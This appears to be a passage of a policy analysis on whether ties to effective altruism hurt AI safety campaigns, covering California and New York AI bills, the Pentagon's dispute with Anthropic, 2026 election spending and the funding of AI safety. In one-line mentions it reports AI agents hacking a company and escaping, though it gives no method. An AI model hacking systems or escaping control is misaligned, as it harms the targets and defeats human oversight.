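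Newsom did not mention any of this in his veto message. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. It could have exempted a small model that controlled a city's water supply, but would have covered a very large one used only to write poems. Earlier that month he had also said he worried about a "chilling effect" on developers who publish their models for anyone to use.

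Newsom also had political reasons to veto the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. AI companies also bring California a great deal of money. Some of these opponents may have distrusted the bill because of its sponsors, and this may have influenced the advice they gave Newsom about innovation. But their ordinary objections were enough to explain their opposition.

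SB 53 required much less of the companies, with no mandate for outside audits or a means of shutting a model down. It followed a report on AI regulation by a group of experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto. By then the federal government had also made clear that it would not regulate AI.

The bill changed more than its EA ties did. Wiener was still the author, and Encode, which has EA-linked donors, was still a sponsor. CAIS was no longer involved, but one of the Secure AI Project's founders had previously worked there. Opponents targeted Encode over its funding while the bill was before the legislature. OpenAI's legal demand for documents covered Encode's communications about SB 53, but the company was looking for evidence of funding from rival billionaires, not from effective altruists.

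The EA tie alone probably didn't sink SB 1047, since nearly the same people got SB 53 signed a year later. Supporters of distance could count dropping CAIS, the sponsor with the best-known EA ties, as a form of distancing, and it may have helped a little. But the industry would have fought an identical SB 1047 from the new sponsors again, because it would still have required audits and exposed companies to lawsuits over catastrophes.

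New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Its sponsor, state assemblyman Alex Bores, wanted developers of the most powerful models to follow safety rules. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC, opposed the original version. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a modified version in December 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Leading the Future had accepted that version. In both states, the industry dropped or softened its opposition when the bill changed, although the bill's backers stayed much the same.

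### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A senior official cited effective altruism when the Pentagon punished Anthropic in February 2026. The military was already using Anthropic's models on its classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or to control fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February to back down, and it refused.

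Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with ties to hostile countries, and told military contractors not to do business with it. In his announcement on X, he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to force the military to submit. Daniela Amodei had tried to play down the company's EA ties a year earlier, but Hegseth still associated it with the movement.

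The EA tie probably did not cause the decision. Hegseth had already threatened to punish Anthropic if it kept its two exceptions, and he would presumably have dropped the threat if it had given them up, whatever its employees' ties to EA. In his announcement the same day, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and did not mention EA. Each man seems to have chosen the insult he thought would work best with his supporters.

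The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI is the best evidence that something other than the exceptions mattered. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If the terms were equivalent, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a position for which it had punished another company.

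But the terms may not have been equivalent. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and relied largely on existing law and technical safeguards to enforce its limits, whereas Anthropic wanted the contract itself to forbid the two uses. OpenAI also had better relations with the administration. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC, while Dario Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. A company with Amodei's politics and no connection to EA might have fared just as badly.

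Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The dispute concerned free speech and procurement law, so Anthropic's lawyers did not need to establish whether it was an EA company.

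### Money and advertisements in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation in place of state laws, raised $125 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) put the funds of Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, at $80 million. Half came from Anthropic, and much of the rest from donors the group has not named.

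NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that the Public First network, which supports regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count, compared with at least $54 million from Leading the Future. The two networks competed mostly in the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

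Voters could easily have seen dozens of these advertisements without learning that AI was the reason for them. Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of talking about whatever voters cared about. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. One told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while another called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. In Texas, Public First's committees likewise praised a Republican to Republicans and a Democrat to Democrats. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

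The Texas Tribune (2026) also found that most of the AI committees' advertisements did not explicitly mention AI, which many voters distrust. There is no reason to bring up effective altruists in an advertisement about immigration or Trump. The committees also had uninformative names, such as Think Big and American Mission. In a Politico poll cited by the technology writer Molly White, Americans named oil and gas groups as the biggest spenders in the elections more often than any other industry. People who don't know that AI companies paid for a campaign are unlikely to know the philosophy of the donors on the other side.

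Leading the Future did hint at the charge when it spoke to journalists. Its spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) that America should not surrender its technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". Leading the Future (2025) wanted candidates who did not "play ideological games" with the economy and national security. People who follow AI policy could probably guess whom it meant, but others might have thought it meant different groups, such as environmentalists or socialists.

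Online, the preferred insult was "doomer". Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked several anonymous accounts to the network around Leading the Future, including a page called "Doomers are dumb". Part of their evidence is that the page switched from general jokes to constant posts about AI around the time the network's non-profit began its public campaign. Timing alone can't prove who ran the page, but whoever did seems to have thought that "doomer" needed less explanation than "effective altruist".

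### Alex Bores's primary

Bores's campaign for Congress is the best electoral test of the EA charge because his opponents used the charge against him. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a wealthy and highly educated part of Manhattan where the primary winner could expect to win the seat in November. Leading the Future made him its first target. Think Big, its committee for Democratic races, opened in December 2025 with an advertisement attacking him for wanting to regulate AI at state level (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Most Manhattan Democrats probably had no objection to state regulation, and Think Big then turned to his past job at Palantir, the defence contractor.

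In March 2026 voters received a leaflet linking Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. According to MEXC's *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel for going*, it claimed that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried, and that "Bankman-Fried's buddies" were now "bankrolling" Bores. Grigera Naón (2026), in *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*, described the leaflet as an attempt to tie Bores to Bankman-Fried's discredited network of donors. Bankman-Fried was a sensible choice for the attack, since far more Americans had heard of him than of EA.

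*AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported in May that Think Big had also named effective altruism, drawing attention to Bores's donations from people affiliated with it. The point was accurate, since people in the EA and AI safety communities had been urging one another to give to Bores since the previous October. DREAM NYC, one of the committees that supported him, spent $2.5 million and had backers with links to both communities.

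But Think Big talked much more about Anthropic. Vlasto said that Bores owed all his support to money from Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded, and Fortune reported that several of Bores's rivals repeated the charge that he was a tool of OpenAI's competitor. Voters could understand that charge without knowing any philosophy. A commenter on Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* thought Bores would have been more credible without Anthropic's "millions", although Anthropic had barred Public First Action from spending the company's gifts on elections. Holly Elmore's warning that closeness to AI companies makes a campaign harder to trust seems to fit this race better than warnings about the EA name.

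Bores lost on 23 June, with 35 per cent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39 per cent in the count Transformer reported. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him. Committees that favoured AI safety had spent over $19 million to support him, including more than $13 million from one of Public First's super PACs and $3.3 million from a committee funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen.

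Lasher had large advantages that had nothing to do with AI. He was a protégé of the retiring Jerry Nadler, who had represented parts of New York for more than thirty years. Hochul, whom Lasher had worked for, endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Traders on the betting market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 per cent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and a 31 per cent chance the day before the vote.

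The attacks may even have helped Bores. They turned a little-known assemblyman into a national figure and brought him the support of Our Revolution, a left-wing group founded by Bernie Sanders. Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, joked that he sometimes wondered whether the attackers were working with Bores. Bores rose in the polls while both sides were spending heavily, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from the attacks and how much from the $19 million.

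No one can rule out that the EA charge caused Bores's defeat, either. He lost by about four points. Each voter who switched from Bores to Lasher would have widened the gap by two votes, so two switchers in every hundred voters would have accounted for all of it. A poll of 500 people has a margin of error of about four points, so it couldn't detect a change that small, let alone show that a leaflet caused it. The race also took place three months before the administration began its attacks on EA, so it can't show how the same leaflet would have done in October.

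Leading the Future had defeated an opponent, but the winner, Lasher, was not an ally of the industry. He had promised to support a national pause on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

### The general election

The industry network's higher success rate is weak evidence that its money changed results, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, or 85 per cent, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 won, or 59 per cent.

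*So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reported that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost. One was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whom the network had given millions of dollars. But her defeat is poor evidence of what voters think about AI safety. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described a Democratic wave that also carried Texas, and a Republican who had taken no money from the AI industry could have lost too.

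Scott Wiener's success is more interesting, because critics had spent two years linking his bill SB 1047 to effective altruism. Public First supported him and he won a seat in the House of Representatives, as did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. The EA charge did not end Wiener's career in San Francisco, one of the most liberal places in the country. An attack that quotes Trump officials would probably have helped him there. Such an attack might have been much more effective in a Republican primary in Alabama, but neither side tested this.

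Even the winners did not always take the positions their backers wanted. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" on AI. The group spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds's successful campaign for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Politicians have to consider voters as well as donors, and by November voters were worried about AI.

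### After the September attacks

Most Americans wanted AI regulation well before the administration started calling supporters of regulation effective altruists. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In November 2025, Pew found that almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. At the election a year later, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

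The questions differed between these polls, so the results can't show whether the September attacks moved opinion by a few points. They do make it unlikely that the attacks persuaded most people to stop worrying about AI. Voters who disliked AI were concerned about their electricity bills, their jobs and data centres planned nearby, and learning about the links between Anthropic's founders and effective altruism would not solve any of those problems. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres.

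It is less clear how much AI affected people's votes. The Daily Caller News Foundation cited exit polling in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Days before the election, however, HR NEWS (2026) wrote in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true, because a voter may sincerely call AI a major factor when asked about it, but name the cost of living when asked for the most important issue. The 56 per cent figure also combines AI safety with data centres, so it may include people who voted against a noisy data centre next to a school but have no opinion about superintelligence.

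In Congress, the change of party control probably matters more than the attacks did. Republican leaders had little reason to embarrass the administration with hearings on AI. After the Democrats won the House, Senator Ed Markey predicted that technology executives would receive a great many subpoenas. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wanted the new majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. That phrase covers Anthropic's founders and EA's richest donors as well as the industry's, so a campaign that depends on them may have to explain the connection to people on the left too.

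New laws would still need Republican support. Trump can veto a bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. If the EA label affects legislation, it will probably be through a few Republican senators who are worried about AI but don't want the White House to accuse them of working with a cult. They could decline to sponsor a bill without saying why.

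To measure the label's effect, a researcher would need two similar proposals put to the same officials at the same time, one with a known EA tie and one without. No such pair has come up. SB 1047 and SB 53 came closest, but the bills differed in content, and Anthropic and OpenAI offered the Pentagon different contracts. Other events could also have affected results. In 2026, AI agents hacked a company, two political networks spent over $110 million, and control of the House changed hands. Suppose accusations of EA ties lost a candidate two points while the swing to the Democrats gained her eight. She would win easily, and her campaign might conclude the accusations had done no harm.

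The same problem affects the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Two weeks after calling the danger from AI a hoax, Trump signed an agreement on "Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. The attacks on EA did not prevent an agreement or keep Anthropic out of it. They may have helped keep it voluntary by making binding rules look like a concession to Amodei. But Trump had already dropped a stricter executive order in May, four months before his officials began the campaign against EA.

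## Whether the field can do without the movement's money and recruits

A campaign can quickly stop using the name "effective altruism" (EA), but replacing the movement's money would take much longer. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. It also helps pay for the courses that bring people who have never heard of EA into the field.

### Who pays for AI safety

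The best recent estimate is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers thirteen funders as of 1 November. Manifund, itself a small funder, drew on grant databases, job advertisements and private messages, and describes many of its figures as best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
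| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit founded in 2019 |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
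| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million | Various |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will provide about 54 per cent in 2026. Its own figures, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), differ slightly. It gives totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and an expected total of more than $1 billion for 2026. With its lower figure for 2025, its share of that year's money would still be 69 per cent. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

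The shares are rough for other reasons too. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient Giving funds groups that make their own grants, and some isn't for AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 89 of the fund's grantees by cause, based on their websites, and finds that AI received 86 per cent of the money.

The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025 and runs its own campaigns. It also leaves out governments. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of more than £27 million with companies and foundations, and two American agencies are offering universities about $1.5 million per project for a year's work on making AI reliable. Governments may pay for more of this research, but they are unlikely to pay a group to campaign against their own policies.

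AI has become famous, but new private donors have been slow to appear and have given little money. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

### How much of it is EA money

The answer depends on which funders count as part of the movement. The Transformative AI Fund counts on any definition because it belongs to EA Funds, but it expects to give only $4 million in 2026, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

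Counting Coefficient Giving as part of EA raises the movement's share to 54 per cent. The foundation chooses causes the way effective altruists do, and it invites applications to run events about EA. But Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label", according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

A wider definition would include Longview, which received early support from Coefficient Giving, and Macroscopic, whose co-founder Jonas Vollmer held influential posts at EA grantmaking funds, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. It would also count SFF and a newer fund, Lightcone Commons, which both rely heavily on Tallinn and Moskovitz. EA's share would then be about 76 per cent. Opponents tend to use the widest definition, while donors tend to use the narrowest.

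A campaign that wants financial distance therefore has to decide which donors to refuse, and this has become harder. Moskovitz provided $29 million of SFF's main 2026 grant round, and Tallinn provided $34 million. A group that turned down Coefficient Giving and applied to SFF instead could end up with Moskovitz's money anyway.

The largest funder outside the movement is the OpenAI Foundation. By November it had not published a list of its AI safety grants, and safety groups had no way to apply for them. Its wealth comes from OpenAI shares, so its money would compromise a campaign to restrain AI companies even more than Coefficient Giving's would. Astralis would suit such a campaign better because it refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, and no single donor dominates it. However, it does not take unsolicited requests.

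### If the largest funder left

Suppose Harbour Policy, the invented institute whose founder talks to officials about jobs and fraud, spends $5 million a year. Coefficient Giving provides $3.5 million of this, and other donors provide the rest. Coefficient Giving's 70% share is close to its share of the whole field's funding in 2025. The institute has $2.5 million in the bank. If Coefficient Giving stops paying and the institute keeps spending at the same rate, its savings will last less than nine months.

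The founder could apply to SFF. Its average grant in the 2026 main round was about $550,000, so she would need six or seven grants of that size to fill the gap. Applications for that round closed in April, and SFF announced its recommendations at the end of September. If she lost her funding in May and the next round followed the same calendar, she would wait sixteen months for an answer. SFF and Manifund both make smaller grants more quickly, but she would probably still have to lay off most of her staff.

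Some real organisations depend even more on one funder. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and does not campaign, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Support us* page, about fifty times the $451,000 it lists from SFF that month. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the hacking incident at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Brookfield Parents on AI, the invented group with an EA funder, might pay its rent by selling cakes, but a laboratory can't pay for expensive computing power that way.

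Other groups have reduced their risk by drawing on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal funders of the research group in 2025, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by the AI companies' industry body.

The Center for AI Safety kept operating after its grants from Open Philanthropy ended. The EA Forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* reported in December 2024 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the centre $1.1 million and its political arm $1.6 million.

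But the centre had to find new donors while most other groups kept theirs. If Coefficient Giving had left the field in 2025, the other twelve funders would have had to give about 3.6 times as much to keep the total the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has advised SFF on its grants three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that many good applicants were already outgrowing what SFF could support. Some effective altruists would also like another large funder. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) acknowledges that AI safety has several other funders, but their combined budgets are smaller than Coefficient Giving's.

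Changing funders can also mean accepting new conditions. The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds has said it does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. A protest group might find that condition harder to meet than a research institute would. But Tallinn wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, so a campaign for a pause may be closer to his priorities than to Coefficient Giving's.

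### Money from AI shares

Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Early in 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has also pledged 5 per cent of its shares.

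Donations from Anthropic's staff could tie AI safety more closely to EA. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer expects EA to have an outsized influence on where Anthropic's staff give. It is uncertain how much of the money will reach AI safety, since donors can also give to malaria nets, farm animal welfare or their old universities.

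The field's income would also depend more on the price of AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund's founder asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude put the chance at 10 per cent, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depended heavily on AI.

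Another of the people he consulted thought a crash might not matter much, because AI safety money would be worth less if AI had stalled. But Anthropic could also lose most of its value because a government closed it down or a rival took its customers, and the danger from AI might then be as great as before.

Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to avoid profiting personally from AI. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. By default, Coefficient Giving now donates any shares it acquires by investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that the donors have no financial interest in the policies they fund. But any return on the couple's older Anthropic stake will go to philanthropy, so their grantees could still benefit if Anthropic prospers.

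### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It had worked mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures, and now wanted to advise many donors. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) added that people often confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations, and that "Open" fit less well because the organisation no longer published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient", the mathematical term for a number that multiplies another quantity.

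Neither that account nor the longer announcement, an essay by chief executive Alexander Berger (Coefficient Giving, 2025), mentioned effective altruism. In both, the foundation kept the movement's way of choosing causes, and it said its mission and values were unchanged. Its leaders may have wanted some distance from EA, but they did not give that as a reason.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that the foundation directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, more than double the previous year's amount. But most of the outside money had gone to global health, according to *The Chronicle of Philanthropy*, so AI safety had gained less independence from Moskovitz and Tuna than the totals suggest.

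Coefficient Giving's opponents quickly adopted its new name but kept making the same complaints. In early 2026, Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* criticised it for criminal justice grants that the foundation said it had stopped making in 2021. InfluenceWatch, a critical guide to non-profits, lists the foundation under its new name, mentions the old one and describes the foundation as "left-of-center". The Dossier and The Stanford Review easily traced AI safety groups' funding back to it.

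These writers investigate foundations, so they are the least likely to be misled by a new name. An official who has only vaguely heard of Open Philanthropy might not recognise it under its new name, Coefficient Giving, and could form an opinion of it without thinking of EA. The press coverage can't show how often this happens.

EA Funds made a similar change in August 2026, when it closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened the Transformative AI Fund. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. The new name no longer referred to the long-term future, but the fund was still part of EA Funds.

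### How people reach the field

In its early years, AI safety had no university programmes or established careers. Campos and Schiff recount that its funders had to back people without the usual credentials. EA supplied many of the recruits. The movement's 2017 survey, which Techdirt quotes, found that newcomers typically joined out of concern about global poverty and took AI more seriously as they learned more.

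The Centre for Effective Altruism called this progression a "funnel" and wrote in 2018 that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone to the next stage. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research David Sacks has relied on, argues in Techdirt that the movement's founders planned a bait and switch from the beginning. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that EA's other causes mattered to him mainly because they might get more people involved in "the actual plot".

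Her quotations show that some influential people wanted poverty to be EA's public face while they recruited for AI safety. The quotations are weaker evidence that the whole movement shared this plan. Holden Karnofsky, for example, was still unconvinced about AI in 2012.

Poverty charities matter less as a way into the field now that AI is constantly in the news. A student who reads about escaped AI agents can apply for a safety course the same day. By September 2025, as Koehler noted, the careers service 80,000 Hours had made helping AI go well its focus. Someone who visits its site for advice on fighting poverty may now hear about AI much sooner than a visitor would have in 2012.

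Some local groups have also dropped the EA label, including the one whose retreat Matt Reardon described. His account and the application figures from MIT suggest that groups without the label reach more people, and perhaps different people, but neither shows how much of the difference is due to the name.

Many of the new routes into AI safety still depend on EA-linked money. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, had made 95 grants to career changers by November 2026, averaging about $59,000 each. It has raised $71 million, including at least $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving, an EA-linked foundation. Coefficient Giving also committed $10 million to help the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Those mathematicians don't need to have a view on effective altruism, but EA-linked money is helping to pay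 for their introduction to the field.

The field has plenty of applicants. In 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33 projects. Yet Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Both could be true if the field has many beginners and few people who can run an organisation. In that case, a campaign that stopped recruiting through EA might find volunteers easily but struggle to find a director.

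### Whether effective altruists do more original work

Some people in the field think it no longer needs EA to supply recruits. A participant in the discussion of Koehler's memo agreed that people can now work on AI safety without EA, but expected this to last only briefly. In this person's view, people had to be odd enough to notice that AI mattered before it was famous. Soon they would have to decide what kind of future to create with it, and EA's habits of thought would be useful again.

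Another participant said that many of the people most excited about AI safety had come through EA, and that this remained true long after it could have changed. Eli Rose's claim that effective altruists outperform others person for person is hard to test, because it requires knowing how many effective altruists and how many others work in the field, as well as how many of the best researchers are effective altruists.

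Caleb Parikh, who thinks nearly all the top contributors hold EA's values, admitted to "some selection bias" because he knows a lot of effective altruists. Such a bias can be large. Suppose a field has 300 effective altruists and 700 other researchers, and one in ten of each group does excellent work. A grantmaker who knows 240 of the effective altruists and 70 of the others will know 24 excellent effective altruists and seven excellent others, if the people he knows are typical. Effective altruists will then be more than three-quarters of the excellent researchers he knows, but only 30 per cent of those in the field.

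The commenter titotal also objected to Parikh's idea of who the top contributors are. The commenter argued that the people who shape AI most are those who build it, and that the most influential of them, Sam Altman, has publicly split with EA. Parikh answered that he meant the people who do the most useful work on making AI go well. This definition is reasonable, but it makes his result depend on his own opinion of which work is useful.

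A fairer test would follow everyone who started an AI safety training programme in the same year, whether or not they came through EA. A few years later, judges who did not know the researchers' backgrounds could rate their work. If the effective altruists did better, the field would have a stronger reason to keep recruiting them, although they might have found AI safety without the movement once AI became widely known.

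Parikh himself raised the possibility that EA was good at attracting such people in its early years but no longer is. The researchers it brought in a decade ago can stay in the field whatever campaigners say about the movement now. Distancing campaigns from EA would mainly affect future recruitment, and the success of earlier recruits is a poor guide to how many new ones would still come through EA.
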